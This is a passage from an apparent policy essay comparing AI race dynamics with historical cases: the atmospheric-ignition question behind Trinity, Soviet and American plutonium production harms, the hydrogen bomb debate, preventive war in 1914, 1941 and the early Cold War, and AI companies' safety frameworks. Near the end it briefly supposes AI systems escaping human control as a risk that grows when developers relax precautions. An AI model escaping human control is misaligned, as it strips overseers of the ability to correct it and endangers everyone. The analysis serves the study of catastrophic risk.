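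tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how far behind China would be if America slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, data and talent and what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips. Whatever comes from American models and research would slow down with them, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, count this as an advantage of domestic pacing.

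Suppose China is six months behind and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If the United States halved its speed and China kept its own, China would catch up in a year. If half of China's progress depended on American work, and that half slowed too, catching up would take two years. Chinese companies might close much of the gap quickly by distilling models that America had already released, but they would need their own research to overtake.

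Theft could end the lead much faster than any of this. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, points to a cybersecurity company that broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. If a small company could do that, a state's hackers could probably steal an automated AI researcher just when it mattered most, leaving America with no lead to use for safety. Harjas concludes that American companies should not push the frontier until they can protect their work, and Parrack likewise counts time to improve security as a benefit of pacing. The chance of theft also makes racing less attractive, because a country that races without protecting its models takes the risk of developing them and then shares the advantage with whoever steals them.

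Others think the lead is hardly worth protecting. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites data from the programming tool Cursor showing that the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. It adds that recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. If this is normal, a frontrunner that slows down may well lose first place but would lose little, because first place brings no lasting advantage. A slowdown would be most dangerous if leads were easy to lose now and became decisive later. Someone who believes this should want better security and tighter chip controls in place before slowing down, and should keep any slowdown shorter than the lead.

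A slowdown that preserves the American lead might still give China a reason to gamble. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten Chinese trade to get a mutual deal. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, a capable laggard gambles because it dreads defeat, and a threat to its economy could easily increase that dread. A promise that the loser would keep its independence and share in the benefits would reduce it, if China could be persuaded to believe the promise.

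## Accident risk in the nuclear weapons programmes

Players in the experiments took risks for a £2 prize, while the people who built the first nuclear weapons thought they were competing for the outcome of a world war. For a short time, some of them also feared that a single explosion could end all life on Earth. Their decisions are better evidence than any game of the risks people accept when they expect a weapon to be decisive.

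### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was possible. One of them, Edward Teller, was already more interested in a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an exploding atomic bomb would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. He asked whether the nitrogen in the air could fuse too. If that reaction sustained itself, it would burn the whole atmosphere.

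Hans Bethe, the group's expert on fusion, did the first calculation. In a 1991 interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and quickly convincing Teller. Robert Serber, also there, remembered it as "a question only for a few hours". In *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992), Serber complained that Oppenheimer had mentioned the question by telephone to his superior, Arthur Compton, who kept it alive. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer went to see Compton in person. Both men were describing events from about fifty years earlier.

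The fullest early calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946. A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the gains by assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough to touch, and that all the energy stayed where the reaction released it. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

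The margin was uncomfortably small at extreme temperatures, with energy losses falling to about 1.6 times the gains at around 100 billion degrees, but no bomb could heat enough air to that point. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature would have taken the energy from splitting every atom in more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, while the Hiroshima bomb contained about 50 kilograms. In a larger volume of air, the hot electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through it. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they could not rule out some more complicated kind of burning and wanted further work.

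Later work confirmed that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975) described computer simulations run at the Livermore weapons laboratory, which he directed. They modelled an explosion about 20,000 times as powerful as the first atomic test, again with exaggerated fusion rates. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

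The danger was therefore never real, but people had to decide whether to go ahead before they knew that. Trinity, the first atomic test, took place in July 1945, a year before LA-602 appeared. Bethe said Konopinski had settled the question before the test. Yet Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. *The Berkeley summer study*, a Los Alamos history, describes a worry that "was not entirely extinguished until the Trinity test". James Conant, a senior science adviser who watched the explosion, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

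Bethe's language also hardened over time. Time reported that soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called public concern about it "very well taken". By 1976 he was writing that ignition had never been a matter of probabilities and was "simply impossible". The statements closest to the event suggest that the scientists were very confident but not quite certain.

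### Compton's three in a million

Compton took the danger more seriously. His remark about preferring slavery under the Nazis comes from a later recollection that Ord (2022) quotes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. In his 1956 memoir, Compton wrote that the bomb must never be made unless the calculations showed reliably that it could not make the air or the sea explode.

No figure for the chance of vaporising the Earth appeared until 1959, when the novelist Pearl S. Buck wrote about a conversation with Compton in the magazine *The American Weekly*. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage.

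Nobody has explained how any calculation could have produced that figure. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of disaster and nothing from which to derive one. In 1976 Bethe wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

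Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did state the three-in-a-million limit. Compton had good reason to correct a false report that he had gambled with the future of humanity, and Kent doesn't know of any evidence that he tried. This argument is reasonable but weak, because Compton died only about three years after the article appeared. The scientists' alarm and their calculations are well established, and the remark about the Nazis is Compton's own recollection, but the limit is second-hand.

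If Compton did set that limit, it implies a very low level of enmity (e). Suppose he saw a one-in-ten chance that giving up the bomb would lead to a Nazi victory. The earlier formula for a rival that might not build then gives a break-even risk of a tenth of e, ignoring any danger from Germany's own tests. A limit of three in a million puts e at 0.00003, so the end of mankind would be about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule. People who call a Chinese victory in AI nearly as bad as a catastrophe put e close to 1.

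Compton's limit of three in a million looks less cautious when converted into expected deaths. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit meant an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. The war killed more than 25,000 people on an average day. If only living people counted, Compton should have accepted that risk for a bomb that shortened the war by a day. Kent argues for far stricter limits, even without counting future generations, to match how governments regulate radiation.

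Ord's main criticism is that the calculation itself could have been wrong. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the scientists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. If there was a 1% chance of a serious mistake in the argument, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition given such a mistake, the risk was ten in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a second team to analyse the problem independently, and a "red team" to argue against going ahead.

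Mistakes of this kind were common in nuclear physics. Serber recalled that in the 1930s Oppenheimer's group failed to explain how stars burn because an experimental result for a nitrogen reaction was wrong. But the argument about ignition was less vulnerable to ordinary mistakes, because it allowed for much more fusion than anyone expected. An independent check would have taken little effort and would have protected mainly against a mistake that nobody had thought of.

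Germany's scientists had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a fission reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. There is little reason to think this worry led Germany to retreat from the bomb. Inside Science attributes the retreat largely to logistics, and Ord quotes Speer's account that Hitler already saw little benefit in the bomb. If Germany had been certain to build one, American restraint would not have removed the danger Teller feared, because a German test would have carried the same risk of igniting the atmosphere.

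### After Germany dropped out

Fear of a German bomb gave the American Manhattan Project much of its urgency, but Germany lowered the priority of its own project in 1942. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million in the three years before it fully committed to the bomb, and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Nearly all the money was therefore spent after Germany had largely stopped competing. American leaders did not know this, and preparing for a German bomb was sensible given what they did know.

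In November 1944, American investigators examined papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg and found that Germany was not close to building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

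According to *Rotblat Account*, the scientists who stayed on the bomb project most often told Rotblat that they were curious to find out whether their predictions were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. His own example could hardly influence them, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving.

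The project's military director, General Leslie Groves, had a different rival in mind, the Soviet Union. Rotblat remembered him saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat said he could not vouch for the exact words, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge.

Many scientists had joined because of the German threat, so it would be too cynical to call that threat an excuse. The war with Japan was also a serious reason to continue. Richard Rhodes writes in his introduction to *The Los Alamos Primer* that Truman's military advisers expected an invasion of Japan to kill tens of thousands of Americans. Groves also believed that only using the bomb could justify to Congress the more than two billion dollars spent on it. Such a motive does not depend on what a rival might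 do, and it grows stronger as a project gets more expensive.

The probability that Germany would build a bomb (p in the earlier formula) had fallen almost to zero, so the acceptable risk should have fallen too. Compton had weighed the end of mankind against Nazi rule. But Trinity took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered, when any remaining doubt about whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere could be weighed only against a longer war with Japan or a weaker position against the Soviet Union. There is no sign that anyone set a stricter limit on risk for that reason. A government that accepts extra risk because of a rival would do well to decide beforehand what news about the rival would make it stop.

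### The Soviet rush for plutonium

The Soviet programme was small during the war, with about 20 scientists in 1943. Stalin ordered its rapid expansion after the Potsdam Conference in 1945, according to *The atomic bomb* (2026). The American bomb thus helped to create a Soviet competitor, which Groves was already preparing for.

The Soviet Union made its plutonium at a secret complex in the Urals, now called Mayak. The first reactor started in June 1948, and the country tested a bomb in August 1949. That year the average radiation dose was about 940 millisieverts for reactor workers and 1,130 for workers in the plant that separated the plutonium. Both doses far exceeded the Soviet limit of the time, around 300 a year, and modern rules generally allow workers an average of only 20 a year. Doctors eventually diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in more than a thousand Mayak workers.

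The deadline led directly to harm in January 1949, when leaks and corrosion forced the managers to empty the reactor. They could have protected the workers by discharging the uranium in a way that ruined the fuel, but there was not enough uranium to replace it, so they had workers pull out tens of thousands of radioactive pieces for reuse. Ord confirms that uranium was a serious constraint on the Soviet programme and that uranium seized in Germany had brought the first reactor forward by about a year.

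Mayak also harmed people living nearby. Between 1949 and 1956, it released about 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river from which villagers drank. The waste contained 2.75 million curies of radioactivity and exposed about 124,000 people, most of whom knew nothing about it. The authorities eventually moved about 7,500 people away. Researchers have since found higher rates of leukaemia and other cancers among villagers who received larger doses.

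In September 1957, a tank of stored waste exploded after its cooling system failed and the waste dried out and overheated. The tank held about 20 million curies, of which about 2 million drifted beyond the site over an area where some 270,000 people lived. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people over the next two years and did not acknowledge the accident publicly until 1989.

The worker doses of 1949 came from a rush to finish the first Soviet bomb, but haste explains the later harm less well. Mayak released about 95% of the radioactivity in the Techa between March 1950 and November 1951, when the Soviet Union already had a bomb and was building a stockpile. The tank exploded eight years after the first test, which was long enough to repair or replace its cooling system. Secrecy and indifference kept these dangers in place after the first bomb was finished. Villagers who didn't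 know what was in the river could not object, and a state that did not answer to them had little reason to spend money on their safety.

The effect of haste is clearer at Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington state. It released about 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine, most of it by 1947. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so used fuel is much safer to process after longer storage. During the war, Hanford dissolved the fuel after only a short wait because Los Alamos needed plutonium. Emissions dropped sharply when the plant later waited longer. The operators knew how to delay processing, and a delay of a few weeks would have protected people living nearby.

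### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended a four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The United States had not used the monopoly to dominate the world, though some Americans had called for a preventive war. Teller and others now wanted a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb.

In October, the US Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and industrialists chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed the idea. The members present were unanimous, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six of them warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil in any light, and proposed inviting other countries to join the United States in pledging not to develop it.

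The six also doubted that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would be decisive. If the Soviet Union used one, they argued, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They did not expect American restraint to stop the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb, but thought the United States could tolerate it. In effect, they were arguing that enmity was low because losing this race would not mean defeat.

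President Truman seems to have focused on whether the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb. By one participant's account, he asked his advisers on 31 January 1950 whether the Russians could make the weapon, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead after a meeting of about seven minutes. He was probably right about Soviet intentions. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

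The United States did not need a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. It tested its first in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, later argued that America could have waited for clear evidence of a Soviet weapon and still caught up before falling dangerously behind. York had the benefit of hindsight, but his argument supports the committee's view that coming second would have been bearable.

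Bethe (1950) agreed with the hydrogen bomb's advocates that it would be better to lose one's life than one's liberty, but rejected their conclusion because he thought a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy both.

Ambition also played a part in this debate. In an interview on the Nuclear Museum website, Serber remembered having lunch with Oppenheimer and the physicist Luis Alvarez during the committee's meeting. Alvarez had come to wait for news, although he had no business there, and was very unhappy to hear which way the discussion was going. Serber thought Alvarez had been looking forward to directing a big project. People whose careers depend on a race may honestly overestimate the danger of losing it.

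In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Ord puts the designers' prediction at about 5 megatons, and *Experiment in Annihilation*, an early account, puts it at 4 to 6. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The designers had assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would contribute almost no energy, but it contributed more than lithium-6, the form of lithium they were counting on.

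Radioactive ash fell on 236 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The miscalculation made the fallout much worse, but the commanders had also gone ahead after forecasts in the hours before the test showed less favourable winds. They did not evacuate the nearest inhabited islands until two or three days after the test. There is no clear evidence that haste caused the scientific mistake, though a wider safety zone would have protected people from its effects.

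Ord uses Bravo to question whether anyone should have trusted the wartime calculation about the atmosphere. The comparison is partly fair, because the Bravo experts had more time and data and still overlooked an important reaction. But they were trying to predict the most likely yield, while LA-602 tested whether even assumptions absurdly favourable to ignition could produce a disaster. The second kind of calculation tolerates much larger errors, so Bravo is a stronger warning about safety margins based on a best estimate.

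### Risks to everyone and risks to other people

In both countries, officials exposed workers and neighbours to dangers they understood reasonably well. Physicists were much more careful about the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They studied it in 1942, wrote it up in 1946 and returned to it in 1952, the year of the first hydrogen bomb test. Ignition would have killed the scientists, the generals and their families, whereas fallout killed people who had no part in the decision. A leader who cares mainly about winning can therefore be careful about ignition but careless about fallout.

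For AI, this suggests that a developer's fear of a catastrophe that ruins everyone may do little to protect people from smaller accidents. Hanford and Mayak also show that speed can directly cause these smaller dangers. However, developers take less care over even a shared danger when it is slow or uncertain. Hydrogen bombs made nuclear war far more destructive for everyone, including the leaders who ordered them, yet both superpowers built thousands. Leaders on each side could tell themselves that deterrence would prevent such a war, but deterrence could not have stopped a bomb test from igniting the atmosphere.

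The evidence comes from a handful of decisions, mostly by two governments in little more than a decade, so it is too limited to separate the influence of a decisive advantage from that of war, secrecy and dictatorship. Survival also biases the record, because nobody would be left to criticise the calculations if Trinity had ignited the atmosphere. The fact that it didn't therefore cannot show that the scientists were careful enough. Only the physics shows that they were right, and later researchers could check it without taking the same risk.

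The ignition question was also unusually easy to take seriously. Bethe reached a first answer within hours, and it allowed the project to continue. Nobody had to give up the bomb for the sake of safety, so nobody knows whether Compton would have stopped at four in a million, or whether Groves and Roosevelt would have let him. AI developers have no comparable calculation of the chance of losing control against which to test companies' published risk thresholds.

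## Decisions for and against war when time seemed short

A government that expects a rival to pull ahead permanently can speed up its own weapons programme, as the nuclear powers did, or go to war while it still has a chance of winning. German leaders risked a European war in 1914 partly for this reason, and Japanese leaders attacked the much stronger United States in 1941. American leaders had a far better opportunity to attack the Soviet Union after 1945 but decided against it.

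### Better now than later

A state fights a preventive war to stop a rival from overtaking it. This differs from a pre-emptive war, in which a state expects an attack very soon and tries to strike first. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that the temptation to fight a preventive war grows if the shift in power looks large, fast and permanent. A shift that gave a rival a decisive strategic advantage would have all three features.

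Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so they should be able to find a bargain that each prefers to fighting. Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that they may fail even when both are rational and agree about who is stronger, because a rising state can't make a binding promise about how it will behave once it is stronger.

Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields income worth 1 a year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so owning the territory forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only 30% from next year on, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. War now is worth 4 to the declining state (60% of 10, minus 2). Sharing the territory equally forever would be worth 5 to each side, so both should prefer that. But next year the rising state could demand 90% of the territory, because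 war would then be worth only 1 to the declining state. Even if the rising state gave up all of this year's income, peace would be worth only 1.9 to the declining state, so it attacks. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 55%, the same concession would make peace worth slightly more than war.

The declining state in this example fears the peace it will have to accept later, though it doesn't expect anyone to attack it. If the rising state were about to gain a decisive advantage and could take everything from next year on, the declining state would fight now as long as the damage it suffered from war was less than 5, half the value of what is in dispute. If the damage were 8, it would give in, so the prospect of a destructive enough war can still deter it.

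### Gambling to avoid a loss

In Fearon's model, states judge a gamble by its average result, but people often don't. In prospect theory, published in 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In one of their hypothetical choices, 80% of participants preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the choice was between a guaranteed loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% preferred the gamble, although its average loss was 3,200.

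Bernard Brodie, an American nuclear strategist, thought politicians would rarely stake everything on a speculative long-term gain. Levy replies that leaders of a declining state see losses ahead whatever they do, which may make them more willing to gamble than Brodie expected.

There is good reason for caution in applying prospect theory to governments. The theory doesn't predict which starting point people will use to measure gains and losses. It describes individuals choosing alone, while a cabinet has to agree and a rival can respond. Choices about modest or imaginary sums may also be a poor guide to choices about war. And a declining state may gamble without any special dislike of losses, as the state in Fearon's model does. To show that prospect theory explains a decision, a historian would have to establish that leaders took worse odds than their own values justified, and the records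 rarely allow that.

### Germany in 1914

German generals were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought without France. But Russia was reforming its army and improving its railways, and the generals feared that by 1917 Germany would no longer be able to win a war against both countries.

Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, wanted to fight before then. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, he called war inevitable and said "the sooner, the better", according to the diary of Admiral Müller, who was there (*The “War Council” (December 1912)*). When Admiral Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half, Moltke answered that the army's position would keep getting worse, because Germany was short of money and its opponents could arm faster. Müller wrote that the meeting had almost no results, though some historians once saw it as the decision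 to start the First World War.

The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was more cautious. In June 1914 he rejected a preventive strike because he thought it would topple several thrones. A month later, after the assassination of the heir to the Austrian throne, he promised to support Austria-Hungary in whatever it did about Serbia. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 2012) describes this as a calculated risk. Bethmann hoped for a short local war that would split Russia from its allies. He would accept a war against Russia and France, which the generals thought they could probably win, but considered a world war that included Britain too dangerous.

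Bethmann's assistant, Kurt Riezler, recorded him in July 1914 as saying that the future belonged to Russia, which loomed over Germany like a nightmare. The original diary entries for that month did not survive, so the authenticity of this record is open to dispute, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. But Bethmann also told a politician in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense", and recalled the generals' claim that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

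Historians disagree about how much fear of decline mattered in 1914. In *New Light on 1914?*, a forum introduced by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), Marc Trachtenberg accepts that preventive reasoning shaped German policy but finds it among French generals too. Dale Copeland replies that only Germany preferred a continental war to a local one, while France and Russia mobilised because they thought war was days away. Stephen Schuker doubts that Germany faced a real threat, since its leaders had no intelligence that a stronger Russia would turn hostile. Other historians deny that Bethmann was thinking of preventive war. Fearon's view seems the most reasonable. German leaders at first hoped Russia would back down, so fear of decline probably made them much more willing to risk a great war but not determined to have one.

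Germany's leaders did not all expect an easy victory in 1914. In late July Moltke predicted that a war would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe", yet he had been pressing for one. Germany was spending only 3.5% of its national income on its armed forces. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that it could have afforded more, but that domestic politics prevented the increase.

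### Japan in 1941

Japan had been at war in China for four years when it sent troops into southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States responded by freezing Japanese assets, which cut off most of Japan's oil.

On 6 September the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told a conference held before the Emperor that Japan was using up its oil day by day while the United States armed at a "fantastic tempo", and that by late 1942 Japan would find it hard to resist (*Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*). But he also admitted that Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will to fight. Even if Japan won a great naval battle, the Americans would probably turn to a long war, which was what Japan least wanted. His best hope was to seize the oil and other resources of South-East Asia quickly and hold on.

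The University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941* records that Japan's leaders agreed to decide on war if diplomacy showed no prospect of success by early October. They already faced a deadline because of their dwindling oil supply, and this added a second.

Japan's leaders did have alternatives. President Roosevelt had proposed that Japan leave Indochina in return for guaranteed access to its goods, and the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, wanted to meet him. In his memoir, reprinted in the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Hearings*, Konoe recalls that the army minister, Hideki Tojo, would agree only if Konoe stayed in office to lead a war should the meeting fail. The American secretary of state also wanted Japan to clarify its intentions before any meeting, especially about withdrawing from China. When Konoe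 and his foreign minister raised a withdrawal on 12 October, Tojo strongly opposed it, according to JACAR, a Japanese historical archive. Konoe resigned within days and Tojo replaced him.

Tojo's government made further offers to the United States while preparing for war. On 29 November it consulted former prime ministers, and two of them, both admirals, advised against fighting even if the talks failed. Another view at the meeting was that Japan must be ready to fight for its existence even if it foresaw defeat. In *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, given at his war crimes trial, Tojo said his government had considered asking the Soviet Union or the Vatican to mediate but had no definite plan for ending the war. Although he had every reason to present the war as unavoidable, he had much less reason to invent the lack of a plan.

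The shrinking oil supply explains why Japan fought in December 1941 instead of a year later, but not why it preferred war to withdrawal. Suppose ruin is worth 0, a successful war 100 and withdrawal 40. War is the better choice only if the chance of ruin is below 60%. Leaders who expected to lose a long war must have put a very low value on withdrawal, or taken worse odds than their values justified, as prospect theory would predict for people facing a loss. But withdrawal was a loss only to someone who already counted the conquests in China as Japan's, since it meant giving up gains made in the previous ten years.

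### The American monopoly

Even after its nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, the United States kept a large lead for years. General Groves wrote soon after the Second World War that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

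NSC 68, a secret policy paper that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, predicted that by 1954 the Soviet Union would be able to gravely damage the United States in a surprise attack. That date played much the same part in American thinking as 1917 had in German thinking. The paper considered a preventive war but rejected it, because an American attack would probably not force the Soviet Union to surrender and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant, and that even a victory would do little to settle the conflict between the two systems.

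NSC 68 recommended rapid rearmament instead of preventive war. After the Korean War began in June 1950, American defence spending rose from about 5% of national output to about 14%. In September 1950, Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

President Eisenhower took the idea of preventive war seriously for a time. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, he wondered in a private memorandum whether the cost of an endless arms race might create a duty to start a war at the best moment. By the following summer he had firmly rejected the idea. He asked senior officers in June 1954 what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins and without a government. In August he told reporters that preventive war had become impossible because it would destroy whole cities. The national security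 policy he approved in January 1955 formally ruled it out.

A president's public statements are weak evidence of his motives, because he would hardly announce that he was considering a surprise attack. The secret paper and the private remarks are better evidence. They give practical as well as moral reasons against attacking, above all that the United States would not have known how to end such a war or what to do afterwards.

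### Decline, alternatives and shared disaster

| | Did leaders expect to decline? | Did they see a tolerable alternative? | Where did they expect the worst damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Yes, by about 1917 | Most did not, fearing that Germany would lose Austria-Hungary as an ally | Most of Europe, including Germany |
| Japan, 1941 | Yes, within about a year | A minority did | Japan itself, if the war was long |
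| United States, 1945–49 | Yes, since the monopoly would end | Yes, alliances and deterrence | The Soviet Union and Western Europe |
| United States, 1950–55 | Yes, by about 1954 | Yes, rearmament and deterrence | Increasingly both sides |

Leaders in every case expected a decline, so that expectation cannot explain why only some of them chose war. The prospect of a shared disaster only partly explains the difference. It mattered greatly to Eisenhower, but Moltke pressed for a war that he thought would ruin Europe, and the United States held back in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to use against American cities.

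Whether leaders had a tolerable alternative to war fits the cases best. The United States could make up for a shrinking nuclear lead by spending more and recruiting allies, whereas German leaders thought they were losing an arms race they couldn't afford. This fits Levy's view that such alternatives weaken the case for preventive war. But what counts as tolerable depends partly on the leaders' values. Konoe was willing to discuss leaving China and Tojo was not, although they faced the same oil shortage. Three cases can't settle the matter, because the countries also differed in politics, geography and the wars they were already fighting.

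### From war to accidents

The American decision to reject preventive war is a poor guide to how much accident risk a government will take. That decision was easier because the United States could rearm instead, and rearmament included developing the hydrogen bomb. A government can therefore refuse to attack its rival and still accept considerable danger in developing a weapon. For a country that fears losing the lead in AI, racing would be the equivalent alternative to war.

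Germany and Japan expected their chances in a war to get worse with every year they waited. An AI developer that waits may fall behind too, but it can use the time to make its system safer, so it has a reason for patience that Moltke and Nagano lacked. However, a developer can more easily persuade itself that the risk is small, because an AI accident might never happen, whereas everyone knew that a great war would kill enormous numbers of people.

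Predictions that time is running out deserve suspicion in both war and AI development. The people who made them in 1912 and 1941 were often military planners, who judged the options mainly by the chances of winning a war. Officials who see American leadership in AI as normal could also see equality with China as a loss and gamble to prevent it, although the experiments on players who fall behind only weakly support this.

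Fearon's commitment problem applies most directly to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that it adds to the risk of war before any state has built a superintelligence. It could also encourage accidents, since a laggard that can't trust the frontrunner's promises has more reason to deploy an unsafe system. Fearon suggests that a rising state may do better to give away some of its new strength. When European powers gained territory, they sometimes let their rivals gain some too. An AI leader could similarly give its rival computing power or a share in controlling the most advanced systems, which would be more convincing than a promise to be generous after winning.

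## What AI companies and governments say they would risk

The leaders who weighed preventive war argued mostly in private, so historians have had to piece together their reasoning from diaries and conference records. AI companies publish their policies on dangerous systems, and some of their chief executives write long essays. These documents can show how bad a company thinks a rival's victory would be, how much accident risk it would accept, and what would make it stop. They are also partly advertising, so the companies' actions matter too.

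### Promises that depend on competitors

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors kept going would help nobody. Anthropic retained a weaker promise to delay development if it was both leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

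Under the weaker promise, a company in second place need not delay, however dangerous its AI is. In a close race, two companies could each think the other was ahead and both carry on. The 2023 policy also had a loophole that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Defenders of the change can say that a promise the company would probably break is worth little. But the change rests on the assumption that a pause by Anthropic would not slow anybody else. In the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one company does.

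In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind similarly warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do much less good unless every developer applies them, and that its own use of them might depend on what others did.

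This reasoning is sound for some dangers and poor for others. A terrorist who can get help with a biological weapon from one company's AI doesn't need another's, so strict safeguards at the second company protect few people. But each company's AI adds its own risk of escaping human control. Suppose one company's AI has a 10% chance of escaping, and a second company relaxes its precautions until its own AI's chance rises from near zero to an independent 9%. The second company is still the more careful one, but the chance that at least one AI escapes has risen from about 10% to 18%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI would decide whether the condition was met.

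OpenAI's framework also requires it to halt further development if a model reaches "Critical" capability, until it has worked out adequate safeguards. One sign of that level is AI that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This is the clearest stopping rule in the companies' frameworks. It would apply just when believers in decisive advantage expect the race to be decided, so OpenAI would face strong pressure to reinterpret it.

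### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

By contrast, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. The Charter said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

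A company that meant this would have an enmity (e) close to zero towards a careful rival. The founders' emails, many of which became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show that they felt very differently about a careless or domineering rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, the laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, the year before.

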